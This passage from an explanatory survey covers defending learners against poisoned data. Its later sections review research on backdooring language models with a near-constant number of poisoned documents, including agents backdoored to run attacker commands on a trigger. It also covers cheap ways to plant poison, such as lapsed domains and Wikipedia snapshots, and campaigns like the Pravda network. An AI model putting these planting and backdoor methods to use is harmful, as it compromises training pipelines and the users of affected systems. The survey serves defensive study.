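A learner may also make assumptions about label errors. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, test for Massart noise, in which each label flips independently with a probability that can depend on the input but never exceeds a fixed limit below one half. Their inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the correct rule is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin.

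A defender can't test for this noise directly, because estimating how often a given input's label flips would require seeing that input many times, and inputs don't repeat in continuous data. Goel and colleagues instead train a classifier and check that no linear classifier would do much better on the same data.

Suppose the trained classifier is wrong on 20% of examples, and an alternative classifier's boundary is tilted 18 degrees from the trained one. With normally distributed inputs, the two disagree on 18/180 = 10% of examples. If the trained classifier's mistakes are no more common there than elsewhere, switching to the alternative corrects 2% of all examples and misclassifies 8% that were correct, so its error is 26%. The alternative can have a lower error only if the trained classifier's mistakes are concentrated where the two disagree. The tester rules this out for every alternative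 at once by dividing the space into strips parallel to the trained boundary and checking moments within each strip.

Under Massart noise, some regions may have fewer mistakes than others, so the check on mistakes must reject only when a region has too many.

If the limit on the flip probability is a fixed amount below one half, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and 1/γ. Without an assumption about the noise, the best known methods take time of about d^(1/γ²). A defender can therefore try the fast algorithm first and use the slow one only if the fast one rejects. The fast algorithm becomes much slower as the limit approaches one half, and it is an open question how much of this slowdown is necessary.

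At exactly one half, the labels may be coin flips. Learning is then trivial, since every classifier is wrong half the time, but testing is hard. A tester that accepts coin-flip labels has to certify that no linear classifier beats chance, and some data with a hidden linear pattern seem impossible to distinguish from coin flips in a reasonable time. Goel and colleagues prove that the d^(1/γ²) running time is essentially unavoidable for algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data, and they prove a similar bound for algorithms in general under a cryptographic assumption.

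When the test accepts, it certifies that the classifier's error on the training set is within γ of the lowest error any linear classifier through the origin could achieve, even if an attacker wrote every example. It doesn't certify that the noise is Massart or that the classifier is accurate on clean data. If the inputs are normally distributed, the targeted attack that tilts a linear boundary by flipping labels in a thin wedge would pass the test, because a slightly tilted classifier fits the poisoned data perfectly.

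### Filtering the data instead of rejecting them

A learner can also try to repair the data. Fitting a polynomial works when an attacker changes only labels, but fails if it can also change inputs, because polynomials grow quickly. A single example with a feature value of 100 adds 100 million to a sum of fourth powers. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, remove such examples before fitting. After discarding the most extreme points, their algorithm works as follows:

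1. Draw a reference sample from the assumed distribution of clean inputs.
2. Consider the low-degree polynomials that are close to zero on average over the reference sample, and find the one with the largest total over the training data.
3. If that total is small, stop.
4. Otherwise, find a cutoff beyond which the training data contain many more points than the reference sample predicts. Remove the points beyond it and return to step 2.

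This resembles the filter for robust mean estimation, which looks for a direction with too much variance. The cutoff limits the share of clean points among those the algorithm removes.

Under strong contamination, the learner's error on clean data is at most 2ε + γ, which is the best a deterministic rule can guarantee in general. The learner doesn't need to know ε. The method covers any class that low-degree polynomials approximate well, including intersections of linear classifiers, convex regions, monotone rules and small logical circuits. The clean inputs must come from a known distribution whose tails are light enough to limit the high moments of polynomials. All log-concave distributions qualify, including normal distributions.

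For convex regions with normally distributed inputs, the running time is about d^(√d) for fixed γ, whereas any tester needs exponential time. If the assumption is true, withstanding poisoned data therefore takes less computation than checking the assumption.

### When most of the data may be poison

Klivans and colleagues also study heavy contamination, in which the attacker can add examples but not delete any, and the added examples may outnumber the clean ones. Let Q be an upper limit on the ratio of all examples to clean examples, and let opt_total be the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves on the full dataset. The learner's error on clean data is then at most Q × opt_total + γ.

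Suppose there are 10,000 clean examples and 10,000 added ones, so Q = 2. If the best rule misclassifies 600 of the 20,000, then opt_total is 3% and the bound is 6% plus γ. The 6% is what the error rate on clean examples would be if all 600 mistakes were on them. If the attacker adds a wrongly labelled copy of every clean example, opt_total is 50% and the bound is 100% plus γ, which is useless. The guarantee therefore helps only if some simple rule fits nearly all the data, including the poison.

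Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q × opt_total, because it can't distinguish clean examples from corrupted ones. Their algorithm requires sandwiching polynomials, a stronger condition than ordinary approximation. The algorithm works for small circuits and intersections of linear classifiers, but not for monotone rules.

Learning monotone rules provably requires exponentially many examples under heavy contamination. Suppose the correct label is always "yes", and the attacker adds an equal number of random inputs labelled "no". With 100 yes-or-no features, monotonicity almost never links the labels of two random inputs. Some monotone rule therefore fits all 20,000 examples perfectly, so opt_total is zero and the learner should have an error of at most γ. But the data would look the same if the correct label were always "no" and the attacker had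 added the inputs labelled "yes".

### Accepting data that are nearly right

Real data are never exactly normal, and an ordinary tester may reject data that differ even slightly from the assumed distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) introduced the first tolerant testers for this framework, which must accept whenever the input distribution is within total variation distance τ of the assumed one. This tolerance weakens the guarantee to opt + τ + γ.

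Klivans and colleagues build a tolerant tester that runs their filter on the data and checks how much it removed. If the filter removed more than a fraction τ + γ/2 of the data, the tester rejects. Otherwise, the learner trains on what is left. It was the first tester for linear classifiers to achieve this optimal error under any fixed log-concave distribution, though its running time grows extremely fast as γ shrinks.

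A tester that has to check the whole distribution needs many more samples if it must tolerate small deviations. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) notes that around √N samples are enough to test whether a distribution over N outcomes is exactly some reference distribution or far from it. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) cites a proof that a uniformity test needs about N/log N samples if it must also accept nearly uniform data. For a million outcomes, that is about 72,000 samples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. Klivans and colleagues avoid this increase because they check only low-degree polynomials.

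Small departures from the assumption also matter when a defender tests whether any linear classifier fits the labels. With d features and standard normal inputs, this takes about √d labelled examples, far fewer than the d or so needed to learn the classifier. In *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) add a safeguard by letting the tester report that the inputs are not standard normal. They prove that a tester with this safeguard needs at least on the order of d^(2/3) examples. For a million features, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even without the safeguard, a tester needs at least this many if it must also work when the inputs are normal but their variance differs slightly between directions.

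Current filters also need a sample from the assumed distribution. A computer can easily generate normally distributed data, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of clean email. A trusted archive of unlabelled messages could serve as the sample if the messages met the condition on tails. Klivans and colleagues list removing the need for such samples as an open problem. Some testers already work for broad families of distributions, so this limit may not be permanent.

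### Rejections that an attacker can cause

When a tester rejects, the defender gets no classifier, so an attacker who can't corrupt the model may still prevent the defender from training one. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester rejects if it estimates that at least a fraction γ/(10d) of examples have an extreme value in some feature. With d = 100 features and γ = 0.1, that is 0.01%, or 100 examples in a million.

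This low threshold is specific to their tester. A tolerant tester must accept if the clean inputs follow the assumed distribution and an oblivious attacker changes at most a fraction τ of that distribution. But an attacker with a larger budget can add enough extreme points to make the filter remove too much. The defender could then train on the filtered data anyway, as the learner for heavy contamination does, but that learner's guarantee requires a limit on Q, which is another assumption about the attacker's budget.

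### Why the data don't reveal the contamination rate

A defender can sometimes show that an assumed budget is too small. For example, if the defender knows the distribution of clean inputs, and the distribution of received inputs is at total variation distance 3% from it, an oblivious attacker must have changed at least 3% of the clean distribution.

It is much harder to show that a budget is large enough, because poison can imitate a natural subgroup. The contamination rate may be zero if the clinics that make up 2% of the insurer's policies are real, but it is 2% if an attacker invented them. When the records are identical in both cases, the defender has no way to tell which is true, however much data or computing time is available.

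The insurer could rule out one of the two cases if it already knew how many of its customers were clinics. Otherwise, it has to look outside the dataset, for example by checking whether the clinics exist.

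## What is known about data and attackers in deployment

A company that trains a language model on billions of web pages can't check each one, so it has to estimate from other evidence how many pages an attacker could plant and how many it would take to do harm.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers studying poisoned pretraining used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is about 155,000 documents of ordinary length, which makes the attack look impractical for large models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker needs that many.

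They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and repeated every combination with three random seeds. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

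Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 means the text is visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while text without the trigger stayed coherent.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The table gives their share of some of the training sets.

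| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million (half the usual data) | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest training set is 43 times the size of the smallest, yet the same 250 documents were enough for both.

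In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, though the attack needed somewhat more of them when they were packed densely into training batches.

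Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. A formula they fitted to these results predicts that a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples, though they caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

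### What a constant count does to a percentage

Suppose a developer assumes that an attacker controls at most 0.001% of the training tokens. In the set of 6 billion tokens, that limit allows 36 poisoned documents, which is too few for the gibberish backdoor. In the set of 260 billion, it allows about 1,550, or six times as many as the attacker needs. So a developer who tests a small model with 0.001% poison and finds no harm can't conclude that a large model would be safe at the same percentage. If the trend continues, no fixed percentage is safe for ordinary training once the dataset is large enough.

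A constant number of poisoned examples is a budget that grows more slowly than the data. Gao and colleagues' learners withstand attacks with such budgets by subsampling or voting over shards. Ordinary training does neither, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that adding clean data does little to reduce the poison's effect.

A theorem that tolerates a fixed percentage of poisoned data becomes more useful as the dataset grows, because the same percentage covers more documents. But such theorems usually bound the average error, which a backdoor barely affects. A vote among models trained on separate shards protects individual predictions, but leaves each model with much less data. To certify a prediction against 250 added documents, the defender needs at least 501 models, even if they all agree. If 260 billion tokens are split among them, each model gets 519 million. At 20 tokens per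 parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion.

Poisoning is more manageable in fine-tuning. Using 500 fine-tuned models, Ghitu and Wicker certified the median request against 249 changes, well above the 50 to 90 examples that were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Ghitu and Wicker leave triggered backdoors as an open problem.

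Attackers may also be able to plant more documents as the training set grows. Souly and colleagues argue that larger models are easier to poison because their training data comes from more places where someone can plant text, while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same.

### Larger models, harder behaviours and later training

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and companies now train much larger ones. Producing gibberish and switching languages are also easy behaviours for a model to learn.

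They also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages in which developers turn a model into an assistant. The backdoors they tried weakened with further training. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and then fine-tuning the Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers almost removed it. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate. But these examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't write them.

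Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour and a more realistic training sequence. They wanted an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, to run a command of the attacker's choice when it encountered a trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages, covering instructions, safety and command-line use.

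Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor survived. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string that someone else had to place in the agent's input, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Allowing 32 attempts raises these rates considerably. If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times.

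Accuracy on ordinary tasks was about the same as for models without poison, so testing on clean inputs gave no warning.

The attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor did. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates on the largest model, using the rare string and a single training run for each rate. With 0.1% poison, 20.0% of requests succeeded, compared with 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). They attributed the slight rise at the lowest rate to chance. So 2,500 documents had little effect, and a useful attack took about 500,000. Because all the models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether the count or the percentage matters for this behaviour. It would be unsafe to assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor, or that a developer's later training will remove one.

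### What it costs to plant the data

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could add poison to a training set.

Carlini and colleagues first looked at ten large image collections whose maintainers distribute only a list of web addresses, usually with captions. Each user downloads the images separately. An image may have changed since the maintainer listed it, and if a web domain lapses, a new owner can serve anything from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. In a simulation on their own copy, changing 1,000 images made a trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. To find out whether anyone still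 downloaded these collections, they bought some lapsed domains and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Their other case was Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever a page contained when the snapshot was taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have got malicious changes to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot, with estimates for other languages ranging from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's edit limits and bans on abusive users to keep a real attacker well below these figures. But an attacker would need far less. Souly and colleagues note that 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for pretraining language models. That is over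 1,600 times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up in their largest training set.

Carlini and colleagues searched two of the image collections for signs that someone had already used the attack, and found none.

Some of these attacks have since become harder. Six of the image collections now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to the most popular download tool that checks the hashes. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. Checking hashes also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hash, so a developer who required a match would discard 62% of the images still available. Most of the discarded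 images had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing.

They suggested holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness.

Developers discard much of what they crawl, so a planted page also has to survive their selection. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for ignoring this step and present a method for estimating how much malicious content remains after it. They conclude that attackers could plant content through public discussion interfaces on other people's websites, which doesn't require owning a site.

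### Campaigns and their measured effects

At least two groups appear to have tried to influence AI systems on a large scale. One is the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network has about 150 sites and mostly republishes material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers. Researchers who studied the network coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text meant for language models, but they wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

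Estimates of the effect differ widely. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for the company NewsGuard, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025. Of the 416 answers they collected, only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified.

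Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and didn't separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false. In their own test, nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions on topics that reputable outlets hadn't covered. They attribute the citations to these gaps in coverage, which they call data voids, rather than to successful manipulation. Their study is small, though, and an attacker could look for such gaps deliberately.

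Neither audit can show that the network changed a trained model. Both tested finished chatbots, and the four that Alyukov and colleagues chose can search the web while answering, so a false claim may have come from a page the chatbot had just read. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who invented a ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists, put himself first and posted it on his own site. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Developers are unlikely to have retrained their models that quickly, so the chatbots probably found the page by searching. Guarantees about training data don't cover this kind of attack, because the chatbot reads the attacker's text after training.

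The other campaign, Poison Fountain, is openly hostile to AI companies. It began in January 2026 and is meant to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect training data. Futurism reports that its members work for major US AI companies, but the claim comes from a single source who spoke to The Register. Red Hot Cyber reports that the organisers don't believe in regulation and see sabotage as the only way to stop the development of AI. Futurism says the project could in theory do damage if it became large enough, but this reflects what the organisers hope for rather than measurements of a trained model.

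In Souly and colleagues' experiments, poisoned models produced gibberish after a trigger but otherwise wrote normally, and the poisoned Pythia model did as well as the original on standard tests. The Register's report, as reproduced in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, traces the Poison Fountain campaign to this work but summarises it more broadly, as showing that a few malicious documents degrade a model's quality. The campaign seems to aim for an indiscriminate attack, and there is no reason to think that 250 documents would be enough for one. However, a campaign that recruits many website owners undermines any defence that assumes an attacker controls only a few sources.

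### Controls that make an assumption true

A developer can limit the attacker's budget by controlling who can contribute data and how much, and so make some assumptions true by design.

Official advice concentrates on such controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) reports that US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, published an information sheet called *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the sheet to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The sheet covers weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a gradual change in the data that can make an old bound on their variance wrong without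 any attack. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, notes that the sheet recommends controls for four phases of an AI system's life. Its ten general steps begin with verifying that sources are trustworthy and that nobody has altered the data, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*.

A developer can use hashes to enforce the assumption that an attacker can't change records after collection. Hashes also help with defences that depend on when each example arrived, because a developer who stores a hash and a date at collection can detect later changes. But a matching hash doesn't show that the page was free of poisoned content when the hash was taken.

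Limiting how much data each source can contribute lets a defender express an attacker's budget as a number of sources. The company that sorts customer messages with 1,000 shard models has certified one prediction against 224 added messages. If it accepts at most five messages from each verified customer, an attacker needs at least 45 accounts to exceed that number. The company could also assign shards by customer instead of by message. Each customer's messages would then affect only one model, and the same vote would be safe against 224 fake customers, however many messages each one sent. The guarantee would then depend on how many verified accounts an attacker can obtain, which the company can influence by making verification stricter.

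Such limits are harder to set for the open web. If a developer accepted one page per domain, the Pravda network's 150 sites could contribute at most 150 documents. With two pages per domain, they could contribute 300, more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. Either limit would also discard nearly everything on large, legitimate sites. A developer could allow more pages from established sites, but attackers can buy the lapsed domains of sites that were once reputable.

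Filtering forces an attacker to plant more poisoned documents, but it doesn't cap how many get through. If a filter catches 99% of them, an attacker who wants 250 to get through has to plant 25,000. That would stop many people, but not an organisation that publishes millions of articles a year. Hu and colleagues add that filters looking for known patterns or anomalies have little to detect when the poisoned text reads like ordinary prose. Removing duplicates probably works better against a network that mostly republishes other people's articles, but it is less effective against an attacker who varies the wording.

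Several defences need some examples that an attacker can't have touched, and good records of where data came from also let a developer set such examples aside. These records are easier to keep for fine-tuning data, which developers often commission, than for pretraining data. But Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who write the fine-tuning data.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what a deployed agent can do, because no developer can be sure that pretraining data are clean. The operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures limit the damage from a backdoor whatever the training data contained, but they protect only against actions the operator recognises as risky.

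For data from the open web, Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether sites agree, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. The rule works best on subjects that many honest people write about. On a subject that only two or three reputable sites cover, it would reject the honest pages because too few sites agree, while an attacker with 150 sites could post matching content on enough of them to pass.
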